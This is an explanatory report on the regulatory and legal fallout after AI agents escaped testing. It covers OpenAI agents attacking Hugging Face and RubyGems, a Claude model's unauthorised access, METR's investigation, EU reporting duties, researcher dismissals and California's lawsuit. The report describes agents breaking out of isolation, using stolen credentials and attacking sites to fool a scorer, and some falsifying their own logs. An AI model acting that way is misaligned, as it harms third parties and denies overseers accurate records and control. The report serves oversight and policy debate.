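Outsiders also revealed the RubyGems case. Independent security researchers published an account on 11 September, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published a week later. They said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems in May and tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report.

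About four months passed between the agents' activity and its publication. If OpenAI's staff knew of it in May, the company kept quiet for most of that time. If they learned of it from the researchers, the company's monitoring had missed what its agents did on a public site. The AI Office would need OpenAI's internal messages to tell which happened, and the answer would determine when any reporting period began.

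In a less dramatic case, agents began using a German-language wiki in May as an improvised forum for talking to one another. Euractiv says OpenAI did not report this case either. The behaviour was apparently common. Several OpenAI researchers later told outside investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

Anthropic disclosed its own incident. During testing, a Claude model reached the internet and gained "unauthorised access" (a phrase Constantin quotes) to three outside organisations. The Commission official's remarks on 31 July imply that Anthropic had gone public by then and had told the AI Office first, though that notice may not have been a formal report.

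| Case | When the agents acted | Who made it public | What the AI Office received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July | Notice before OpenAI's announcement, and a formal report |
| Anthropic's three organisations | Summer | Anthropic, by 31 July | Notice before publication |
| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers, 11 September | No formal report as of 18 September |
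| German wiki | From May | Already public by mid-September | No formal report as of 18 September |

Hugging Face noticed the attack and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, six days before the alert that started OpenAI's investigation. A victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack. OpenAI might still have traced it through the stolen credentials it found on 20 July, but the victim could not have protected itself until then.

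### METR's investigation

OpenAI let METR, the non-profit evaluator, examine how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The investigators were unpaid but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

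OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had locked it away.

Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them on impossible exercises. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

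Some agents also falsified records of their own actions, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The investigators found only small tests of the technique, aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people, though they could not rule out subtler cases. This matters for reporting laws because an authority investigating an agent's actions will ask for its logs, and the agent may have altered them before the company has read them.

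OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which covered seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the events in May, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the company's safeguards and the way the company investigated. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators state that, except where they noted otherwise, the removals left out nothing important to their conclusions.

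The three investigators had more material than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They caught errors in its work, thought it too charitable towards the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

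The investigators' frankness probably makes their account more reliable, and their persistence improved the evidence. OpenAI at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, it provided a much broader set of 1,196. A company less interested in a credible outside report could have refused. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so it does not explain why staff let the test of 27 June continue, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

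### Which cases were serious incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, and the company contained it, so serious harm to property is the best fit among the harms the Act lists. The agents copied private code and took control of parts of a live system. Copying data arguably leaves the owner's property intact, and the Act does not settle whether it counts as harm to property. If the private data included personal information, the break-in might also have breached data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right.

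Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Suppose, for example, that an agent escapes from a test at Tolland and gets into a dam's control system. It looks around for an hour, finds nothing useful for its task and leaves. Tolland's controls have failed as badly as OpenAI's did, and the agent could have flooded a valley. But it harmed nobody and broke nothing, so Tolland can argue that there was no serious incident. Whether the authority hears of the escape promptly would then depend on what the agent happened to do after escaping.

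The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, narrows this gap because its five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies regardless of the harm they cause. The Hugging Face attack fits that category better than it fits harm to property. Anthropic's case probably fits too, since unauthorised access to three organisations is a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense, although it is arguable whether the breach was serious if the model did little once inside.

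The code might have required a report before the Hugging Face attack. On 5 July OpenAI found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and its responders already had reason to suspect the company's own agents. If that was a serious breach, the report was due by 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could answer that it had contained the problem within a day and that no one outside the company had been harmed. That answer is reasonable, but it shows how much the duty to report depends on a company's own judgment of what is serious.

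On the public evidence, the case for calling RubyGems a serious incident is weak. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw is not a serious incident, and OpenAI says it cannot confirm that there was even an attempt. The wiki case is weaker still, because filling someone's website with machine-generated text is a nuisance and perhaps an expense for its owner, but hardly serious harm. Under the code, either might count at most as a near miss, which requires no separate incident report.

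Euractiv infers from the pattern that OpenAI may be reading the duty rather narrowly. That seems right, but the narrow reading is also close to the literal one. The problem is that OpenAI alone decides whether the duty applies. It has the logs that would show whether its agents did any damage at RubyGems, and if it doesn't file a report, it does not have to explain to the AI Office how it reached its conclusion. A duty that began when an agent gained access to an outside system without permission would be easier to apply, since staff can usually establish access long before they can assess harm, but it would also produce reports about trivial events. In early September the Commission had warned developers to take incident reporting seriously, but a warning cannot change the definition of a reportable incident.

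### Security incidents and misalignment findings

OpenAI's handling of these cases also reflects a distinction between security incidents and findings of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Companies have long had teams and deadlines for security incidents, such as someone breaking into a computer system. They have traditionally treated a model cheating in a test as a research result, which might interest the people who train the next model but never reach the people who notify regulators.

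OpenAI's technical report concentrates on the security lessons from Hugging Face and leaves the handling of "alignment incidents" in training and testing to a continuing review. The company also acknowledges that agents' behaviour does not always fit existing categories, and it plans a procedure for escalating misalignment that would specify which teams must respond and who may stop a test. On 16 September it published further cases of misalignment and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster, according to Euractiv.

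The distinction between a security event and a research finding is useful to engineers, because a stolen password and a badly trained model need different repairs. The Act's definition, however, depends on the harm a model led to, regardless of how the developer classifies the event. If agents had seriously damaged RubyGems, calling the event a misalignment finding would not have excused OpenAI from reporting it.

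The label can still affect what gets reported, because it determines who in the company looks at an event. The team that saw an agent reach the internet in May could easily have regarded this as another case of a model cheating. Someone who knew the reporting rules might have asked whose systems the agent had reached. On the same day, in what OpenAI describes as an unrelated test, agents used leaked credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. If anyone at OpenAI noticed this at the time, a short message would have let Hugging Face cancel the credentials and watch for similar activity seven weeks before the attack.

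### Whether the research exemption applies

All of this assumes that the AI Act's exemption for research before a model reaches the market does not cover the tests. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the think tank cep, Küsters argues that the exemption does cover them, so the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules even though it is the most consequential AI security incident so far. The exemption's exception for real-world testing may not change that, because OpenAI never meant to test its agents on Hugging Face. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts are asking whether the EU should amend the law to cover risks from models still in testing.

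The literal argument for the exemption is strong, but its consequences are odd. The Act would cover a developer that deliberately tested an agent on a consenting company's live systems, but not one whose agent attacked a company that had never consented. Protecting scientific freedom and innovation does not require outsiders to bear the damage from failed experiments in silence. A court could reasonably hold that the exemption covers the test but not a resulting attack on a third party. It could also hold that only the legislature can draw that line.

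Part of the attack may fall outside the exemption anyway. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95 percent of the agents to the internal research model and about 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as publicly deployed. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in July, its tests on Sol took place after the model reached the market. Agents running on Sol executed code on one of Hugging Face's server workers and copied a small part of a private dataset. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested lacked the usual safeguards and so was not the product it sold. The actions of Sol's agents, considered separately from those of the research model's agents, might also be too minor to count as serious harm.

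OpenAI reported the attack under the Act, which suggests that it did not rely on the exemption at the time. The report does not prevent it from relying on the exemption now. A cautious company may report an event without being sure it has to, and under the code a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### The Commission's requests and possible proceedings

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. The unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic first provided documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this step as an investigation of both companies.

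Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. She did not name the recipients. On 9 October she had told the AI Act's scientific panel that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other things, the environments in which models run.

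Accounts conflict on when the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mätzler dated them to 24 August, while Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic theirs in October. Virkkunen was already speaking of the first requests in the past tense on 9 October. They most likely went out in August and became widely known in October. The office may also have sent a general set to several developers in August and a further set about the incidents to these two companies later.

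On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies. Stanciuc relays that these could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies". Bloomberg's sources said the Commission had wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations based in the EU. Such effects would strengthen a case, because the duty to mitigate concerns risks at Union level.

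The same sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Against OpenAI at least, this is a more promising basis for a case than the reporting duty. The company did report the Hugging Face incident, and a case about RubyGems or the wiki would require proof of serious harm, which nobody has yet produced. The Commission could argue that by 5 July OpenAI had ample reason to expect its agents to break out, and should not have resumed the tests on 7 July with the controls it had. OpenAI would no doubt invoke the research exemption. It could also object that the Commission had no power to impose fines until August, though that would be a weaker defence of practices that continued after that date.

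To impose a fine, the Commission must also find that the breach was intentional or negligent. It would need to know what the on-call staff understood on 27 June when they advised against stopping the test, whether anyone disagreed, and who approved the restart. OpenAI's technical report gives the decisions but little of the discussion behind them. Staff could report that discussion to the AI Office through the Office's whistleblower tool.

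## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the week of 28 September 2026, about a month after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the attack, and Korbak was its technical contact for METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, but the researchers say they did nothing outside their jobs. Regulators increasingly rely on outside evaluators, but American law gives little or no protection to employees who tell an evaluator more than their employer allows.

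### Two accounts

*The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). A week later the three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

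The reasons for the dismissals are disputed, and most of what the public knows about those reasons comes from the researchers' letter and their posts on X. Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers or that Korbak dealt with METR on the company's behalf.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
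| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from material before sending it |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened the email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI has not publicly confirmed any of these reasons. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and did not link the firings to METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports a slightly different statement, that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests the work with the evaluator was part of the complaint, which fits what Korbak says he heard.

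Korbak says OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. The company describes its investigation as "thorough", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Yet the researchers say they learned of an allegation about a shared board-level memo only through rumours, and never had a chance to respond to it. If the memo played a part in the decision, the failure to hear their response is a serious weakness in the investigation, because they may have had an innocent explanation.

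OpenAI's silence about the details doesn't show that it has something to hide. Employers often say little about misconduct to protect former employees' privacy or avoid harming their case in a later lawsuit. If the researchers did disclose a secret, a full public explanation might disclose it again.

### What the researchers may have shared

Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) instead describes a suspected leak of model designs. A description of how OpenAI arranges its computers could help a hacker, while the design of a model would be more useful to a competitor.

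Model designs were already a sensitive subject. On 1 September, the news site The Information had published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns the technique had raised. Safety researchers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works, and some designs may leave them less to read. The three deny being the article's source and say it undermined their efforts to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. If so, they had a good reason not to leak, but one of them could still have said something careless to someone else.

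According to the most specific public account of the evidence, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of METR's co-investigators on the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI had already trusted him with its agents' transcripts, though that doesn't mean he was entitled to all of OpenAI's other information.

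Disappearing messages show that the participants did not want a permanent record, but not what they discussed. Many people use the setting out of habit. If the chats concerned the investigation, it was still a poor choice, because the researchers now have less evidence that they kept the company's secrets, though OpenAI also has less evidence against them.

Free Press Journal reports that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. That case was separate, but it gave OpenAI reason to worry about security and may help explain why the company reacted strongly to chats it could not read.

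### Applying the law

The three acknowledge that they communicated with outsiders. Korbak dealt with METR, and Balesni shared material while working on commitments between companies. Some disclosures therefore took place, whether or not they included anything confidential. The reason Wang recalls for the dismissal, opening an email, does not involve a disclosure.

California protects employees who report a violation of law and, for some safety staff, a catastrophic danger. Neither side has described the information in those terms. A description of OpenAI's servers would not qualify unless it showed, for example, that the company had broken a security promise in its published safety framework. Evidence that a new model hid its reasoning might support a report of danger, but the employee would have to explain how that could lead to a catastrophe.

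The recipient of the disclosure is a bigger obstacle to protection. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote in a post quoted by Nolan that California protects whistleblowers who disclose information to the government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not those who go to "private third parties or the press". METR and Redwood Research are private organisations, so a disclosure to either falls outside the protection even if it reveals a crime. Bullock knew of no law that protects such a disclosure, and thought it "probably shouldn't be" protected.

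An obvious reason for that view is that anyone can found an AI safety organisation. A private group may have no legal duty to keep a developer's secrets and has no power to make the developer fix anything. Bullock also said the lack of legal protection did not make the firings right, and withheld judgment until more facts were known.

California law also requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that there is a violation or danger to report. The researchers say they were doing authorised work with the support of senior colleagues, not that they were reporting wrongdoing. That is a good defence against a charge of misconduct but a weak basis for a whistleblower claim, because someone who sends a document to get technical advice is not necessarily reporting anything.

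They might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside the company. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni discussed his work on monitoring with board members and top executives. If he told one of them that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, the law would protect that conversation, and he could sue if it contributed to his dismissal. The letter does not say he made such a report.

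The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would not have changed much, because its list of permitted recipients also leaves out private evaluators. Illinois may offer broader protection from January 2027, because its amended whistleblower law does not name a recipient. If that wording covers disclosures to the press, as METR thinks it may, it would also cover disclosures to METR.

### Casar's objection

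On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote, "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and asked what OpenAI was hiding. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called for slower development while his company was allegedly firing "the very people hired to keep us safe".

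On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent Altman a letter with 11 sets of questions. As Constantin reports, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted a promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and they wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

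Casar's word "whistleblowers" doesn't fit either account very well, since OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on information and the researchers say they followed them. But his broader concern has some support. Citing *The New York Times*, the lawmakers wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention these warnings.

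That omission is a good argument for protecting staff who talk to Congress, since lawmakers had asked the company about the incident and received an incomplete answer. It is a weaker argument for protecting disclosures to private groups. The promise Casar requested also needs limits, because "safety information" could include a model's design as well as a failed test.

The lawmakers set a deadline of 13 November, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer. That would take a committee subpoena, or a lawsuit in which a court ordered OpenAI to produce its records.

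### Should the law protect staff who talk to evaluators?

Suppose Tolland invites an evaluator to review its cyberattack tests and hands over every result except the one from 3 March. Marcus, the tester in San Francisco, notices the gap. He could fix it with one sentence telling the evaluator to ask for that run, but California's whistleblower laws probably wouldn't stop Tolland from firing him for sending it.

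Lawmakers could protect disclosures to approved evaluators. Marcus could then write to someone who understands the test and is already looking at the files. But every approved evaluator would be another place from which secrets could leak. Evaluators are often small, and their staff change jobs. Several developers may also use the same evaluator, so a spy who wanted the designs of three leading models might find it easier to break into one evaluator than into three developers. Approval would therefore have to depend on a binding duty of confidentiality and on good security, and few evaluators may be able to afford good security.

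Alternatively, the law could require Marcus to go through the government, as California's does now. He could tell the attorney general about the missing test if he reasonably believed that leaving it out broke the law, and officials could pass the question to the evaluator. Fewer recipients would then learn the developer's secrets, and they would have legal duties to protect them. But a government collection of reports on developers' weaknesses would be an attractive target for foreign hackers, and this route is slow. METR's three visits to OpenAI were all within nineteen days. The EU's AI Office can take seven working days just to confirm that it has received a report, so an evaluator might have left before anyone read Marcus's message properly.

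Leaving the matter to contracts gives the developer the most control over its secrets. A contract between Tolland and its evaluator could name the staff who may talk, the subjects they may discuss and the channel they must use. But Tolland writes these terms and could forbid the exact sentence Marcus needs to send. The evaluator might not insist on better terms, because it depends on Tolland's goodwill for future access. METR's investigators admitted to a similar worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

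Strict contracts can also weaken security overall. An employee who cannot safely talk to an evaluator may talk to a journalist instead, and someone did talk to The Information about Astra.

The best compromise is probably to protect disclosures to evaluators whose work the law requires. These would include the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 and the experts the AI Office can appoint to examine a model. Both work under rules that a developer cannot rewrite, and a regulator relies on their findings. The law could protect employees' reports of a missing test or a false statement when sent through a secure channel, but not the release of source code or model designs. Contracts would still govern informal conversations with other safety groups.

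Such a law would probably not have saved the three researchers' jobs. OpenAI had invited METR voluntarily, and personal Signal chats are not the kind of channel a legislature would approve. But the law would have given Korbak a written standard to follow during the investigation, when, according to the letter, OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time".

### Whether remaining staff are afraid to speak

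Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated them, have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are well placed to hear this from friends at the company, but they also have an interest in the claim and are the main source of evidence for it so far. OpenAI's account is no more independent. In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR, which might notice if its contacts at OpenAI became more guarded, declined to comment on the firings.

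Forlini describes continued conversation and controversy among OpenAI's staff after the dismissals, so they had not all fallen silent, though complaining about a colleague's firing is safer than telling an evaluator about a failed test. Better evidence would be a drop in the number of concerns staff raise internally, or an anonymous survey from before and after the dismissals. One rough baseline is the public petition for slower development of the most advanced AI, which 394 OpenAI employees signed in July, so many of them were willing to disagree openly then.

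The claim is plausible even without such data, because an employee who does not know which rule the three broke cannot be sure of following it. OpenAI's history adds to the uncertainty. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaking. The Information noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said that the company had warned him for sharing a security memo with its board, an account thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*.

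OpenAI could remove much of this uncertainty, without revealing anything about the three researchers, by writing rules on what staff may send an evaluator, which channel to use and whom to ask when they are unsure. The three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the research leader wrote in the memo that OpenAI "strongly" agrees with their recommendations.

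## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can issue subpoenas and sue, whereas the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI could not compel it to answer. Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to a BBC report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

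A group of attorneys general from other states had already written to OpenAI on 4 August, asking it to preserve its records and warning that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026), which had joined the letter, announced its own subpoena on 24 August.

### Unfair competition and public nuisance

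The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two state laws. One of them, Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, forbids "unfair competition". The state has to prove that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, but not that it harmed a competitor. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law. Courts have used several tests of unfairness, and a common one weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if nobody relied on the deception or lost money.

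Private parties can sue under section 17200 only if they have lost money or property. Four nonprofits must meet that requirement in a broader suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They filed it four days before Bonta filed his.

Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public officers take action against a public nuisance. The state must prove a substantial and unreasonable interference with health, comfort or the use of property that affects a community or a considerable number of people. It must also prove that OpenAI created or helped to create the interference. In the best-known Californian precedent, an appeal court in 2017 held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. The companies later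 settled for $305 million.

That case shows that nuisance law can apply to a company's past business decisions. However, the paint was still on the walls when the court ruled, while the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two and a half days. Bonta therefore argues that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing practice of testing dangerous models without enough control, which threatens any computer connected to the internet. A judge may hesitate to treat a risk of future attacks as a present interference. The claim that OpenAI misled the public looks easier to win, if the state can show what happened inside the company.

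Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change the practices in question, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties. Penalties under the unfair competition law cannot exceed $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the judge counts as a violation. If each of eighty escaped agents counted as one, the penalty would be at most $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But a court can also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

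### Why the state did not need SB 53

The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had explained that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under that law, because nobody had died or been injured, the damage was not catastrophic, and the agents had escaped from a safety evaluation. The last reason is doubtful, because the law's exception covers only evaluations designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability. Even if the exception did not apply, the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

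Other parts of SB 53 fit the allegations better. Bonta accuses OpenAI of departing from its internal policies and misleading the public about safety. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published safety framework, or if the statements concerned catastrophic risk, each breach could carry a penalty of up to $1 million, 400 times the limit under section 17200. The state may not yet have the documents to prove such breaches. It could also use SB 53 indirectly, by citing a breach of it as an "unlawful" practice under section 17200. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) expects the attorney general to enforce California's training-data disclosure law this way, because that law has no enforcement clause of its own.

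The state relies on general laws, so it does not have to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI can object that the legislature chose that threshold deliberately, after the governor had vetoed a duty of reasonable care, and that a court should not use general laws to restore the vetoed duty. The California Supreme Court held in 1999 that an unfair competition claim fails if the legislature has permitted the conduct, but that failing to forbid conduct is not the same as permitting it. The objection probably fails because SB 53 does not permit a company to test hacking agents in a poorly contained environment.

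A win for the state would also help insiders. A ruling that reckless testing is an unfair practice or a nuisance would establish that it violates the law. California's Labor Code would then protect Elena, who sells Tolland's models, if she reported such testing to the attorney general, even if the danger fell far short of a catastrophe. Today, she would have to persuade a court that she had reasonable cause to think the testing was unlawful, without a ruling to cite.

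### What OpenAI allegedly knew

The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", and no court has tested them. Many concern what OpenAI knew, although section 17200 does not require proof of intent. But knowledge can support the nuisance claim, as it did in the lead paint case, and judges consider wilfulness when they set penalties.

The most striking allegation is that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. (Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the state's press release gives the figure as "at least 80".) A court can use a company's own admission against it. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, since an agent that opens a forbidden web page is a smaller matter than one that takes over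 a server. The dates matter even more. If OpenAI knew of fifty cases before July, it had ample warning that agents could escape its test environment. If it found most of them when it reviewed old logs in August, they are better evidence about its monitoring than about what it knew when it ran the tests.

Bonta also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The state will eventually have to say which it means, because the charge that OpenAI endangered the public "knowingly" is supported only if staff saw the signs and ignored them. If staff missed the signs, their monitoring may have been poor, which could still make the testing unfair.

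The complaint conflicts with OpenAI's published account of how the company learned it had lost control. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned this from Hugging Face, days later. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company learned it from an alert in its own systems. Either version is embarrassing, since the victim had stopped the attack about a week before OpenAI found out, but the difference bears on whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all.

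OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that these assurances were deceptive because OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. To prove this, Bonta needs the text of each policy and the records of what staff did, which OpenAI has apparently not handed over. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to withhold some material, such as details of flaws it had not yet repaired.

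If the allegation is accurate, the state sued without the internal messages it most needs. Discovery gives the state another way to get them, by letting each side in a civil case demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath.

In the complaint's introduction, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI staff who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The quotation shows that people close to the work take the danger seriously, and it helps to justify a quick court order. It is weak evidence against OpenAI, because it is a forecast about the whole field and mentions no test, date or decision. The two employees who reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring before the attack would be far more useful witnesses. Korbak and Balesni, who worked on OpenAI's own investigation before the company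 dismissed them, might be too. A confidentiality agreement does not generally excuse a witness from answering a subpoena.

### OpenAI's reply and the federal inquiry

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". Pusateri cited OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for spotting misaligned agents, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

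OpenAI disclosed far more about the attack than the law required, and a judge may give it credit for that. But the argument that every laboratory has the same problem could backfire, because a danger the whole industry had identified was foreseeable. Common practice is also not a complete defence, as the case of the tugboat without a radio showed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is examining OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says that on 14 October the FTC sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing documents suggests that the FTC, like Bonta, wants to compare what the companies promised with what they did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from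 Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

### Negligence and foreseeability

Bonta's suit would not compensate anyone whose systems the agents damaged. Tort law allows injured people to seek compensation by suing those who wronged them. In a negligence claim, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their harm. The harm must also have been foreseeable, which generally means that a careful company would have anticipated that kind of harm, though not necessarily the exact sequence of events.

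*Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that tort law already binds AI developers, even without AI-specific legislation, because everyone owes reasonable care to people whom their activities foreseeably put at risk. In one of its examples, a model writes a computer worm during a test, and the worm gets through a flaw in the company's containment and damages machines around the world. Two years after the paper was published, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in a broadly similar way, so the company would find it hard to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. Courts have begun to hear negligence claims against AI companies. The National Law Review cites a 2025 ruling in Florida that let part of a suit over a user's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI.

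Companies' public warnings strengthen the case for foreseeability. The nonprofits' complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Such a remark helps show that a company expected serious harm, but a plaintiff needs something as specific as Tolland's test of 3 March to identify the precaution the company should have taken.

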